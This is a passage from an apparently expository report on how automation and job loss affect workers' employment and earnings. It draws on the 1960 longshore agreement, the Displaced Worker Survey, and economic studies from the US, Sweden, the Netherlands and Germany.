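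Weber also accepted the critics' main point, that retraining does not create jobs. If a town has one vacancy for a welder and two trained applicants, training a third can only change who gets the job. Training can raise employment when a vacancy would otherwise stay open because no applicant has the skills, and Weber expected it to work best when the economy was already close to full employment.

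### The West Coast longshore agreement

West Coast longshoremen, who loaded and unloaded ships, bargained to stay in their old jobs. Their work rules limited the weight of each load and fixed the number of men in a gang. On October 18, 1960, their union, led by Harry Bridges, gave up many of these rules in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). Employers could bring in labour-saving machines and stop using men they did not need. In return, they guaranteed the jobs of existing longshoremen and paid for early retirement and death benefits.

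Employers got most of the financial gains from mechanization on the waterfront. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* puts the industry's savings from 1960 to 1966 at about $200 million and the workers' gains at about $29 million, roughly a seventh as much. But the workers kept their jobs. In a 1979 passage quoted by Air Freight News, Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, wrote that employers had laid off no one and earnings had risen, though union membership had declined. He also mentioned a temporary setback for the men. As a former union official, Fairley was not neutral, but a wave of layoffs would have been hard to hide.

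If Fairley was right, the agreement displaced no workers, so there is no capture rate to calculate. The existing workers gained through pay, pensions and security, without having to find newly created jobs. A study that looked only at moves into new jobs would not count these gains.

The agreement did less for workers who were not full members of the union. "A" men, the full members, could claim everything in it. According to the encyclopedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, "B" men, who were only partly registered, could claim the union's ordinary welfare benefits but not the new ones. Men who would have joined the trade in later years could claim nothing. As membership shrank, some of them presumably had to look for work elsewhere, and they do not appear in any count of layoffs. They are examples of Buckingham's worker who is not hired, and the agreement protected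 existing longshoremen partly at their expense.

The longshoremen's bargaining position was also unusual. Shipping companies needed the ports and could not move them, whereas Armour could close a plant. Kremen notes that many manufacturers found it cheaper to build an automated factory in another area than to convert an old one. A job guarantee at the old factory would have been hard to enforce once the company had left.

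Contracts could occasionally also give the new tasks to existing workers. Killingsworth describes a car company that bought a machine tool controlled by instructions on a tape and assigned an engineer outside the union to prepare the tapes. The union objected, and an arbitrator ruled that the company could not exclude toolmakers from the programming because working out distances and angles had always been part of their job. A union official thought the ruling might affect 100,000 jobs nationwide, but Killingsworth doubted it.

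At a rubber plant the decision went the other way. The company automated a mixing machine and told a supervisor to watch the controls. The arbitrator allowed this because supervisors there had long done similar work. In both disputes the new task went to the group whose old work was most like it. That rule helps existing workers when automation changes their own trade, but gives them little claim to new jobs in other fields. Unions were weak or absent in most data-processing offices, where much of the new computer work was.

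### The 1966 commission and a change of trainees

By the mid-1960s some writers believed that automation had made the old remedies useless. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution argued, as The New York Review of Books summarised it, that automation was a radical break with earlier mechanisation, that technological change was accelerating, and that high unemployment proved both points. In August 1964 Congress set up a 14-member commission to examine such fears. Only two members, Howard Bowen and Robert Solow, were economists.

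The commission rejected the group's conclusion in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). It accepted that technology was changing quickly, but blamed the high unemployment since the Korean War mainly on demand that had grown too slowly to employ a growing and more productive workforce. Its best-known phrase was that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", but it did not assume that displaced workers would be fine. It thought the growth of demand largely determined how many people were unemployed, and technology helped determine who they were. Its recommendations included public jobs for people who could not find other work and a minimum income for poor families.

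The fall in total unemployment supported the commission's view. The rate was about 5.0% when Congress created the commission and 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966 (Conversable Economist, 2014). If machines had made large numbers of people unemployable, a business boom should not have brought unemployment down so far. But the rate does not count people who have given up looking for work, and it does not measure pay. It would not have counted a former meatpacker as unemployed if he had retired early or was sweeping floors for half his old wage.

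The boom also changed whom the government trained. With unemployment below 4%, Congress amended the 1962 Act in 1966 and reserved 65% of the programme's resources for people "not ready for competitive employment", mostly poor people with few skills. The change had probably begun earlier. In fiscal year 1966, which ended before the new rule could have had much effect, 59% of the men in classroom courses had not finished high school. The programme grew from 59,000 participants in 1963 to 296,000 in 1968, but it no longer focused mainly on displaced workers.

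Researchers who later evaluated the 1962 programme studied different kinds of trainees depending on the year they chose. LaLonde warns that the economist Orley Ashenfelter, who used trainees from 1964, studied a more advantaged group than several other researchers did. LaLonde concludes that four decades of American programmes consistently improved the employment prospects of disadvantaged adults, but that the findings for displaced workers are unclear.

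### The dip in earnings before training

Ashenfelter obtained the Social Security earnings records of everyone who had begun classroom training under the 1962 Act in the first three months of 1964. Many researchers had already evaluated such training, but he observed in 1978 that economists widely agreed they knew very little about its effects. The records showed that trainees' average earnings had fallen shortly before they enrolled, which helped to explain why so little was known. According to Smith's *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs*, researchers have since found the same pattern, known as Ashenfelter's dip, in many other programmes.

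A small example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a course held in 1964 teaches nothing of any use, and the trainees would have recovered from a bad year without it:

| Average yearly earnings | 1962 | 1963 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | $5,000 | $3,800 | $5,300 |
| Comparison group | $6,000 | $6,100 | $6,300 |

From 1963 to 1965 the trainees' earnings rise by $1,500. The comparison group's rise by $200, so the course seems to have added $1,300 a year:

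($5,300 − $3,800) − ($6,300 − $6,100) = $1,300

If the evaluator starts from 1962 instead, both groups gain $300 and the estimated effect is zero, which is correct.

Measuring from an earlier year does not always solve the problem, especially for displaced workers. Suppose the trainees had lost good jobs permanently and would have earned only $4,300 in 1965 without the course. The course then adds $1,000 a year to their earnings, although the figures in the table stay the same. Measuring from 1962 would make this useful course look worthless, while measuring from 1963 would still exaggerate its effect. The evaluator needs to know how much of the drop in earnings was temporary, and cannot learn this from the trainees' own earnings.

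Comparing trainees with people whose earnings had also dipped would still give the wrong answer. Heckman and Smith, in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, found that a change in labour force status, such as a move from work into unemployment, best explains who enters a programme, rather than the fall in earnings itself. Someone who earned $3,800 because he lost his job in August has different prospects from someone who earned $3,800 in a steady part-time job. Heckman and Smith greatly reduced the error by accounting for these changes in status, but Social Security records contain earnings but not the reasons for them. Later programmes that chose their trainees by lottery could avoid the problem, because the winners and losers had, on average, the same dip.

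## Surveys and earnings records of displaced workers since 1984

The Displaced Worker Survey has supplemented the monthly Current Population Survey of about 60,000 households every two years since January 1984, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Technical Note*.

### How the survey works

Interviewers ask people aged 20 and over whether they were displaced from a job in the previous three calendar years. Most published results cover long-tenured workers, who had held the lost job for at least three years and usually had more to lose than someone displaced after a few months.

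The survey has no question about whether technology caused the job loss. Suppose one bank replaces 50 clerks with software and another moves the work of 50 clerks to a cheaper country. All 100 clerks would probably report that their employer had abolished their position. A machinist whose firm went bankrupt because a competitor had better robots would report a closure. The survey therefore cannot be used to count the jobs lost to automation, and many workers could not say how much technology had contributed even if asked.

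The survey also relies on memory, although asking about the past three years, rather than five as it once did, should reduce the number of job losses that people forget. It has no built-in comparison group either. If four in ten displaced 60-year-olds have no job, displacement cannot explain all of them, because many people that age retire anyway.

The re-employment rate is lower than the share of displaced workers who will eventually work again, because some lost their jobs shortly before the survey. By January 2026, a worker who lost a job in January 2023 had had three years to find another, while one who lost a job in December 2025 had had a few weeks.

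### The January 2026 results

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) gives the latest figures. Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million long-tenured workers lost jobs they had held for at least three years, 746,000 more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. (Another 4.1 million lost jobs they had held for less time.) In January 2026, 66.1% of the long-tenured workers had a job again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% were neither working nor looking for work. The re-employment rate had hardly changed from 65.7% two years earlier.

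About 44% of the displaced workers had lost their jobs because the employer abolished the position or shift, 33% because the employer closed or moved, and 23% because there was too little work. The first group probably includes most of the people software replaced directly, but it also includes people who lost their jobs to mergers, outsourcing and budget cuts.

Re-employment rates fell sharply with age, from 72.9% at ages 25 to 54 to 57.3% at 55 to 64 and 38.6% at 65 and older. They varied little by previous occupation. Across the five broad occupational groups, they ranged from 65.2% in services to 69.2% in sales and office work, and the bureau treats them as about the same. About 45% of the workers had received written advance notice, and their re-employment rate was not statistically different from that of the others.

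In the later round, about 49% of workers who had lost one full-time job and found another earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in January 2024. The bureau kept the same questionnaire, according to *Supporting Statement B*, one of the documents it filed to get the survey approved, so a change of wording cannot explain the drop. Wages across the economy had risen unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, which probably made it easier for workers in the earlier round to match their old pay.

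The 49% also leaves out everyone without a full-time job. About 1.6 million of the 3.3 million had gone from one full-time job to another. If those who did not report their old pay were like the rest, then

0.49 × 1.6 million ≈ 0.8 million

so only about a quarter of all the long-tenured displaced workers were back in full-time work at their old pay or better.

### Re-employment and newly created jobs

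The 66.1% counts displaced workers who found any job, including one that already existed, so it is not a capture rate. A bookkeeper who loses her job and replaces a retiring bookkeeper counts as re-employed, though nobody has created a job. Interviewers record the occupation and industry of both the old and current jobs, so researchers can sort displaced workers by type of work, as Goldman Sachs has done for jobs exposed to AI. But interviewers do not ask whether the current job existed before the worker took it, and the official occupation codes are too broad to identify most new job titles.

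The survey shows that at most 66.1% of the long-tenured workers could have been in newly created jobs in January 2026. The true share must be far lower, because so many vacancies arise when someone leaves an existing job.

### Earnings losses over many years

Researchers have mostly used employer and tax records to measure how much displaced workers lose in earnings over a decade or more. The first widely accepted estimate came from Pennsylvania's records. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-term losses averaged 25% of what workers would otherwise have earned each year.

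The workers in this study had a lot to lose, because they had been at their firms since at least 1974 when they left between 1980 and 1986. Jacobson and colleagues compared them only with workers who stayed with one employer, which excluded anyone who later quit, fell ill or lost a job for another reason. The 25% loss is therefore measured against a job that would have turned out to be secure, and it probably overstates the loss relative to an ordinary job.

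The losses depended only slightly on age and sex, and more on the local labour market and the worker's former industry, though they were not confined to a few declining industries such as steel. Even workers who found new jobs in similar firms had substantial losses, so Jacobson and colleagues, in a 1992 working-paper version of their study, blamed "the loss of some unidentified attribute of the employment relationship". Much of the later research has tried to identify that attribute.

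In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used Social Security records to follow men who had worked for at least three years at larger firms and then lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Over the next 20 years, men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their earlier pay, with later losses discounted by 5% a year. Men laid off when unemployment was above 8% lost 2.8 years of pay. A firm that automates during a recession may therefore harm its workers about twice as much as one that does so in good times.

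The losses also last. Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021) describes research in which displaced workers still earned 20% less than others after 15 to 20 years. Most of them must have found work long before then, so the loss must come largely from the kind of work they found.

### Lost hours, lost employers and lost skills

Displaced workers can earn less because they work fewer hours or because they are paid less per hour. Most earnings records do not include hours, but Washington State's do. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) uses them to study people who lost long-held jobs between 2008 and 2010. Five years later, these workers earned about 16% less than workers who had kept their jobs. The paper attributes this mainly to hourly pay, which dropped when the job ended and recovered slowly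 at best.

Some firms pay everyone well, from the cleaners to the managers, and a worker who leaves such a firm may lose that advantage. In Washington, this explained only 11% of the loss in earnings and 25% of the fall in hourly pay. Lachowska and colleagues think the main causes were that workers had skills that were useful only in their old jobs, and that they lost employers who happened to suit them.

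If they are right, a worker can take a newly created job at an employer that pays well and still earn much less than before, because the job does not use his skills. Creating good jobs nearby would then solve only part of the problem.

### Skill requirements in job advertisements

Technology could destroy the value of a worker's skills while he still has a job. For example, an employer might keep a draughtsman who has drawn plans by hand for 20 years because he is reliable and the old drawings still need changing. If the firm then closes, he may find that every other office wants someone who can use design software, and end up in a lower-paid job in a warehouse.

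Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that changing job requirements account for 45% of the decline in earnings after job loss. They measured these changes with a database of nearly all the job advertisements posted online in the United States. For each occupation, they subtracted the share of advertisements that asked for a computer or software skill in 2007 from the share in 2017, so an occupation in which the share rose from 30% to 50% would score 0.20. Requirements rose in every broad group of occupations, most for architects and least in work such as transport and food preparation.

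Braxton and Taska's *Online Appendix* (2022) includes a simple model of what should follow. New technology raises pay in an occupation by a fraction γ for workers who can use it. The others must move, if they lose their jobs, to an occupation that pays a fraction η less. If π is the share of workers who lack the new skill, displaced workers lose on average when

π × η > (1 − π) × γ, or π > γ / (η + γ)

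Suppose the software raises draughtsmen's pay by 10%, and those who cannot use it end up in jobs that pay 20% less. Displaced draughtsmen then lose on average if more than a third of them cannot use it. Pay in the occupation still rises, so anyone who looked only at that would think draughtsmen were doing well.

Between 2007 and 2017, pay grew faster in occupations with larger increases in computer requirements, and their share of employment neither rose nor fell. But workers who lost jobs in these occupations did worse than other displaced workers. Braxton and Taska matched their scores for the change in each occupation's computer requirements to 6,742 people in the Displaced Worker Survey who had lost a job and found another. Pay fell by about a further 3.5% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of extra change in requirements.

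Joblessness does not explain the difference. Workers from fast-changing occupations were no more likely than others to lose their jobs, were unemployed for about as long, and were just as likely to find work. They were somewhat less likely to drop from full-time to part-time hours. But they were more likely to move to a lower-paying occupation. About a third of all workers in the sample did so, and each standard deviation of change in the old occupation raised the chance by 14.6 percentage points.

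Of the displaced workers who left the fastest-changing occupations, nearly 80% moved to one that had required fewer computer skills in 2007, compared with about 30% of those who left the slowest-changing occupations. Other differences between the workers probably explain part of this gap, since each standard deviation of occupational change raises the likelihood of such a move by only 6.6 percentage points once Braxton and Taska control for those differences.

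They take these moves as a sign that the workers no longer had the skills their old occupation required. The effect on pay was almost the same for workers aged 25 to 44 as for those aged 45 to 65, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that employers prefer younger applicants. The effect was also the same for people who had been out of work for seven weeks or less. Seven weeks is too short for skills to go out of date, so these workers had probably fallen behind while still employed.

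Employers are hiring in the workers' old occupation, but the jobs require skills that many of these workers never learned. This comes closer to explaining why displaced workers might miss out on new jobs than any of the survey's own figures.

### How Braxton and Taska reach 45%

The 45% comes from a simulation in which workers with different levels of skill choose among ten groups of occupations, ranked by how often employers ask for computer skills. The best available technology improves by 1.5% a year. Every new job uses it, but an existing job may keep using older technology, so a worker can hold a job that no employer would hire him for today.

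Braxton and Taska set up the simulation to match actual earnings and unemployment, and then removed one cause of losses after another:

| Version of the simulation | Fall in earnings after job loss |
|---|---|
| Complete | 7.63% |
| Without technological change | 4.16% |
| Also without skills specific to an occupation | 1.53% |

The share that they attribute to technology is

(7.63 − 4.16) ÷ 7.63 = 45.5%

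The loss of occupation-specific skills accounts for 34.5% of the earnings loss. The remaining 20% comes from starting again after years of working up to better-paid jobs. When occupations are divided into 15 or 20 groups instead of ten, technology's share is about 43%. In an earlier version of the study, part of Braxton's *Essays on Macroeconomics and Labor Economics* (2020), it was about 50%.

In the simulation, technology accounts for 45% of a 7.6% fall in pay, or about 3.5 percentage points. The simulation imitates the Displaced Worker Survey, which measures the loss as the gap between a worker's old and new pay. The Pennsylvania workers' 25% loss was relative to people who kept their jobs. The simulation does not show that technology caused nearly half of that larger loss.

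The share assigned to each cause also depends on the order in which Braxton and Taska removed the causes. Technology and occupation-specific skills interact, since a worker who has to change occupation because of new software also loses the benefit of his experience in the old one. Braxton and Taska removed technology first, which assigns this joint effect to technology. Technology's share might well have been smaller if they had removed occupation-specific skills first.

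Braxton and Taska checked the simulation against Social Security records of 8,000 workers who had been on layoff and 166,000 who had not. In the year of the layoff and the five years after it, workers from an occupation with an average change in requirements lost about $40,900, again with later losses discounted. Those from an occupation with no change would have lost about $24,700. The difference is 40% of the larger figure, close to the simulation's result. Almost all of it came from people who changed occupation. Those who went back to their old occupation did about equally well whether or not its requirements had changed.

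Still, nearly every occupation saw some change, so the $24,700 is an extrapolation. The losses are also measured in dollars rather than percentages, which probably explains some of the gap. Occupations with fast-rising computer requirements tend to employ more graduates, who earn more, and a 20% loss is $16,000 for a worker earning $80,000 but $8,000 for one earning $40,000.

Another problem is that people in fast-changing occupations change occupations more often even when they haven't been laid off. In the monthly survey, each standard deviation of change raised the chance of recording a new occupation within a year by about 7 percentage points among workers in general, about the same as among displaced workers. Braxton and Taska see this as evidence that new technology pushes out employed workers too. But 36% of all workers in that sample appeared to have changed occupation within 12 months,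 which seems far too high. Some had probably described the same job in different words.

Other measures of technology show an effect in the same direction, but a smaller one. Employers might ask for more skills because they have plenty of applicants, as they did after the 2008 crisis. Braxton and Taska therefore repeated the analysis with O*NET, an official database that draws on surveys of people who do each job, and found an extra loss of 2.3% per standard deviation instead of 3.5%. With newspaper advertisements from 1982 to 2000, the extra loss was 1.3%. Rising demand for social or manual skills had no clear effect, so the result seems specific to computers.

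Braxton and Taska measure how the advertised jobs in an occupation change, so they miss jobs that employers no longer advertise. Their study therefore does not cover automation in the narrow sense, as when machines replaced telephone operators and employers stopped advertising the job. Their result shows how much a layoff costs, whatever its cause, not how many layoffs technology causes.

*Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) measures automation more directly, by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of workers' tasks. It separates inventions that save labour from those that make workers more productive, and finds that exposure to the labour-saving kind lowers earnings. This supports the broader claim that new technology can reduce workers' pay, without relying on job advertisements. The 45% figure does rely on them, and is best treated as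 a rough estimate for workers who found another job.

### Which workers lose the most

An average loss can hide large differences between workers. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023, revised March 2026) studied about 180,000 Swedish workers with at least three years' service who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed between 1997 and 2014. The researchers matched each of them with three similar workers at workplaces that stayed open. Unlike Jacobson and colleagues, they did not require the comparison group to keep their jobs afterwards, and they counted people with no earnings as zeros instead of leaving them out.

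On average, displaced workers earned 24% less than the comparison group in the first year and 8% less after ten years. Around 13% had no earnings from work in the first year, compared with 3% of the comparison group.

To find out who lost most, Athey and colleagues used a machine-learning method called a causal forest. A program divides the workers into two groups by some characteristic, such as whether they are over 50, and picks the division that makes the estimated losses of the two groups differ most. It then divides each group again, and so on. Thousands of repetitions on random parts of the data give a predicted loss for each worker. A program that tries so many divisions will find some patterns by chance, so the researchers predicted each worker's loss using only closures at other workplaces. They then ranked the workers by predicted loss and measured what each tenth had actually lost:

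| | Hardest-hit tenth | Least-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings loss in the first year | 46% | 5.9% |
| Total loss over seven years, in years of earlier pay | 1.98 | 0.36 |

Much of this gap exists even among people who left the same workplace at the same time. Within a single closure, the most vulnerable tenth lost an average of 40% of their earnings, and the least vulnerable tenth lost 12%. Losing a generous employer cannot explain this difference, because these workers all lost the same employer.

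The workers who lost most tended to be older, with less schooling and longer service. They were more likely to have worked in manufacturing and in routine occupations, and they often lived in thinly populated areas with high unemployment. No single characteristic predicts the loss well, though. Athey and colleagues sorted workers into 80 combinations of age and schooling, and in nearly every one they could identify a quarter who lost more than 30% and another who lost less than 15%.

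The hardest-hit workers had earned less than the typical displaced worker before losing their jobs, and similar workers who kept their jobs also had poor prospects. The hardest-hit workers were also more likely to lose their jobs. The estimated risk was 40% lower for the least-affected tenth.

Lower-paid jobs explain much of the loss for workers in the middle of the ranking. For those at the bottom, the main reason is that many of them went years without any job, new or old, or never worked again. Few moved to another area for work, and they were no more likely than others to switch industries.

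This probably explains why age mattered so much in Sweden and so little in Pennsylvania. Jacobson and colleagues left out the quarter of workers who had no later earnings. If older workers suffer mainly by not finding work, a study limited to people who found it will miss most of their disadvantage. In the American survey, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were much less likely than younger ones to have a job in January 2026, which fits this explanation.

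Braxton and Taska's explanation also does not fully account for the Swedish results. Their study found the largest changes in computer requirements in occupations with many graduates, and no effect of those changes on whether people found work. In Sweden, better-educated workers lost the least, and the worst losses came from not working. A displaced architect who never learned the new software may well lose more than one who did, but both will usually lose less than a 58-year-old machine operator in a small town.

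Athey and colleagues also looked for a simple rule that an employment office could use to find the people most in need of help. The best rule based on two characteristics gave priority to older workers in routine occupations, because the study found that they lose the most when their jobs end. Routine jobs are also the easiest for machines and software to take over, but the Swedish workplaces closed for many reasons, so the study does not show that automation ended these workers' jobs.

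## Workers in shrinking occupations and automating firms, 1980 to 2020

Displaced workers are only some of the people affected when an occupation shrinks. Others keep their jobs, leave before being laid off, or never enter the occupation. Economists have therefore followed everyone in declining occupations or at automating firms, whether or not they lost a job.

### Fewer people entering routine work

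The share of Americans working in routine occupations has fallen since the 1980s. These occupations consist mostly of tasks that follow explicit rules, such as assembly or bookkeeping. Either more people left this work or fewer entered it, as happened with telephone operators.

*The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014) tracks movement into and out of routine jobs, using the monthly Current Population Survey from 1976 to 2012. Interviewers return to the same address for several months in a row, so the data show when someone changes occupation, loses a job or stops looking for one. The paper calculates how much smaller the decline in routine employment would have been if each rate of movement had stayed at its earlier level. Three changes explained nearly two-thirds of the decline: unemployed people became less likely to find a routine job,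 people outside the labour force became less likely to take one, and routine workers became more likely to leave the labour force. The rise in departures mattered mainly before 2007, while the fall in entry mattered most after the 2008 crisis.

Changes in the population's age, schooling and other characteristics explain at most 30% of the decline in routine manual jobs and less than 10% of the decline in routine office and sales jobs. Most of both declines happened because people with the same characteristics became less likely to enter routine work or stay in it, and the change among young people had the largest effect.

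Incumbents, the workers already in these occupations, were affected too. A laid-off assembler who cannot get back into assembly counts as a missing entry, just like a school leaver whom no factory hires. According to VoxEU, unemployed routine workers became less likely to return to routine manual jobs. Until the 2008 crisis they switched to other kinds of work more often than before, but mainly to office and sales jobs, which were also in decline, or to low-paid services such as food preparation. They did not move into well-paid professional work in greater numbers.

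Routine office workers, many of them educated women, did better. They gained by moving up to better occupations, according to *The who and how of disappearing routine jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014), a column on the same research. In a separate study, Cortes (2016) followed individual American men for years at a time and found that the more able men in routine jobs tended to move up into professional and managerial work, while the less able tended to move down into services. Men who stayed in routine jobs had significantly slower wage growth in the long run (Cortes, 2019, *The individual-level patterns underlying the decline of routine jobs*), so the decline of routine work could hurt even men who never lost their jobs.

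Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, found that the groups who moved out of routine work also account for much of the growth in low-paid service work and in the number of people without jobs. In their model, automation alone explains only a fairly small part of these changes, including the decline in routine work.

Occupations that stop recruiting grow older, as Autor and Dorn (2009) confirmed for the United States in *This Job Is "Getting Old"*. They then looked at places that had specialised in middle-skilled work in 1980. As that work declined, graduates there moved into both better and worse occupations, but the gains in well-paid occupations went almost entirely to young graduates. Older graduates increasingly worked in lower-paid occupations.

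### Swedes in occupations that later declined

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed Swedes who in 1985 worked in occupations that later shrank. The 1985 census sorted workers into about 1,400 occupations, and official registers recorded their earnings and employment up to 2013. The main results cover 877,324 people aged 25 to 36 in 1985. Most people have settled on an occupation by that age, and everyone in the group was still under 65 in 2013.

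Workers in declining occupations are hard to compare with other workers because people do not choose occupations at random. Someone who expected typing jobs to disappear would have avoided them, so those who became typists anyway may have had fewer alternatives. Edin and colleagues therefore looked for unforeseen declines, using an American careers guide, the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*. Its 1986–87 edition described 401 occupations and forecast how fast employment in each would grow. The researchers compared it with the 2018–19 edition and counted an occupation as declining if it had lost more than 25% of its American jobs. They then matched these occupations to Swedish ones. In 1985, about 13% of Swedish employees worked in a declining occupation, including typists, telephone operators, machine fitters and seamstresses.

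Suppose the 1986 handbook predicted average growth for two occupations, but one had lost half its jobs by 2016. Workers in that occupation were unlikely to have foreseen the decline if the government's forecasters had not, so comparing them with workers in the other occupation shows how an unexpected decline affects them. American job losses are a better measure of decline here than Swedish ones, because Swedish employment in an occupation would also fall if Swedes left it for better pay elsewhere, and the decline would then look harmless.

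The researchers also controlled for each worker's age, sex, schooling, county and earnings in 1985. To check whether this was enough, they used scores from the tests that Swedish men took when they enlisted for military service. Men in occupations that later declined had scored about 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations lower than other men, but the difference nearly vanished among men who were alike on the other measures. The same was true of differences in their parents' schooling and earnings.

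On average, the losses were modest. Among workers who were alike in 1985, those in declining occupations saw employment in their occupation fall by about a third relative to the others. Over the next 28 years, they earned about 5% less than the others and spent about six months less in work. When Edin and colleagues added the forecasts and compared only people in related occupations and industries, the loss was about 2% of earnings and two months of work. It was smaller partly because the shock was smaller in these closer comparisons, with employment in the declining occupations falling by only a fifth to a quarter relative to the others.

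If workers in other occupations gained from new technology, as seems likely, the real average loss was smaller than these gaps. But former typists may have crowded into neighbouring occupations and held down pay there, in which case the gaps would understate the loss. The researchers tested for this by leaving out occupational groups that contained both declining and other occupations, and the estimates rose to between 3% and 6%.

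Even a few per cent of career earnings is a substantial loss. On a closely related measure, workers lost between one and 2.2 years of pay at their starting level. The losses built up gradually and were largest during the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s. They were about the same in occupations where the handbook linked the decline to new technology.

Workers limited their losses partly by changing occupation. By 2013, 29% of the whole sample still worked in their 1985 occupation. The share was 11 percentage points lower among workers who started in declining occupations than among similar workers in other occupations, though some of those who left were not working at all. The registers do not show whether workers moved into newly created jobs, so the study gives no capture rate.

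Workers aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost somewhat more working time, four to eight months, and about half of that loss came from retiring slightly earlier.

### Why the lowest earners lost most

Edin and colleagues also ranked workers by their 1985 pay within their occupation. In declining occupations, the lowest-paid third lost between 8% and 11% of their earnings over the 28 years, and between 1.2 and 1.4 years of work. They spent an extra 63 days registered as unemployed and an extra ten days in state retraining, which together account for only 22% of the work they lost, by the more cautious estimate. The registers do not show how they spent the rest of that time. They may have looked for work without benefits, taken private courses or spent time outside the labour force.

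In Sweden, low earners in shrinking occupations lost more than high earners, whereas a simple theory of occupational choice predicts the opposite. In that theory, people become typists because they earn more at it than they would in another job, such as cashier. A badly paid typist could probably earn nearly as much working as a cashier, so if typists' pay falls, she can switch and lose little. A highly paid typist usually has much more to lose. Changing occupation must therefore have been harder for Sweden's low earners. Edin and colleagues suggest that people who would be good at a new occupation also find a job in it faster.

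Let s be the loss of someone who stays in the declining occupation, m the loss of someone who moves, and p the share who move. The average loss is then

s − p × (s − m)

Suppose typists who stay lose 20% of their pay. Half of the better typists move and lose 8%, so the average loss among all better typists is 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 20% = 14%. A quarter of the weaker typists move and lose 16%, so the average loss among all weaker typists is 0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 20% = 19%.

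In Sweden, people who left declining occupations did not clearly do better than those who stayed. The lowest-paid third of workers were more likely to leave than the middle third. The highest-paid third also seemed more likely to leave, but the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers' preferred explanation is that high earners left by choice, while many low earners left because they had lost their jobs. Changing occupations can help some workers and hurt others, and counting the moves doesn't distinguish between the two.

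### Dutch firms that automate

An occupation can take decades to shrink, but a firm automates at a specific time, which makes an event study possible. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) studied Dutch firms in all private industries except finance, using what the firms reported spending on automation each year. This spending comes in bursts, so a sharp rise shows when a firm automated, according to a summary by the Public Policy Institute (2025). The data cover 35,580 firms from 2000 to 2016, with about 5 million workers in an average year. The study compared workers at a firm that automated with workers at firms that automated later.

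After a firm automated, its existing workers became more likely to leave. Over five years, they lost an average of 9% of one year's earnings because they worked fewer days. For someone earning €40,000 a year, that is €3,600 in total. But this average includes the many workers who carried on as before. If one worker in ten had borne the entire loss, each of them would have lost 90% of a year's pay.

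Losses were larger for workers who were older, had a mid-level education or worked in smaller firms. *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2023), another version of the study, adds that long-serving workers lost more, that rates of pay hardly changed, and that benefits replaced only part of the lost wages. Automation displaced far fewer workers than mass layoffs do, and more gradually. Age seems to matter mostly because older workers spend longer without a job, as in the Swedish study of workplace closures by Athey and colleagues.

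The same researchers found no such losses when they looked at firms' spending on computers. A firm may buy computers to help its staff work, and an automated warehouse so that it needs fewer staff. General figures on technology investment combine the two, so the harm may not show up in them.

Robots also had unequal effects on workers within Dutch firms. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) used customs and trade records to find firms in manufacturing, construction, transport and related industries that imported robots between 2009 and 2020. These firms produced about 15% more than similar firms and employed about 4% more people, but labour's share of their income was about 5 percentage points lower. Real wages fell by about 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots could do, such as those in routine manual jobs, and rose by about 3.4% for the others.

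Much of this gap reflects who worked at these firms. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each worker's wages only with their own wages at other times, the loss shrank to 1% and the gain to 1.5%. Firms that bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots could not do. The researchers also counted a firm as a robot user if it imported at least about €2,500 worth of robots over the whole period. Such small purchases probably affected few workers, so including them may have made the average effects look smaller.

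Even at a growing firm, existing production workers such as assemblers could therefore lose hours and pay while the extra 4% of jobs go to engineers and salespeople from outside.

### German factories with robots

In Germany many factory workers stayed with their employers after robots arrived, and moved to different work there. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, studied 402 German counties from 1994 to 2014. Robot counts exist only for national industries, so the researchers predicted how many robots each county would receive from its mix of industries. The car industry added a little over 100 robots for every 1,000 workers. If a fifth of a county's workers made cars in 1994, that industry alone would add about

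0.2 × 100 = 20 robots per 1,000 workers

to the county's predicted total. The average county had about 4.6. A German industry might have bought robots simply because its sales were booming, so the researchers also used robot purchases by the same industries in seven other European countries to isolate the part that came from better technology.

Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and about two more jobs in other industries. Most of the new jobs were in services that firms buy from other firms, such as computing, cleaning and security. Because German social security records follow individuals, Dauth and colleagues could divide these changes by where people had been in 1994. The table shows the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers, as a percentage of all jobs in the county in 1994.

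| Workers in 2014, by their position in 1994 | Manufacturing | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| At the same plant | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| At another plant in the same sector | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 | +0.57 |
| In the other sector, same county | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| In another county | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Temporarily without a job | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.47 | +0.72 |

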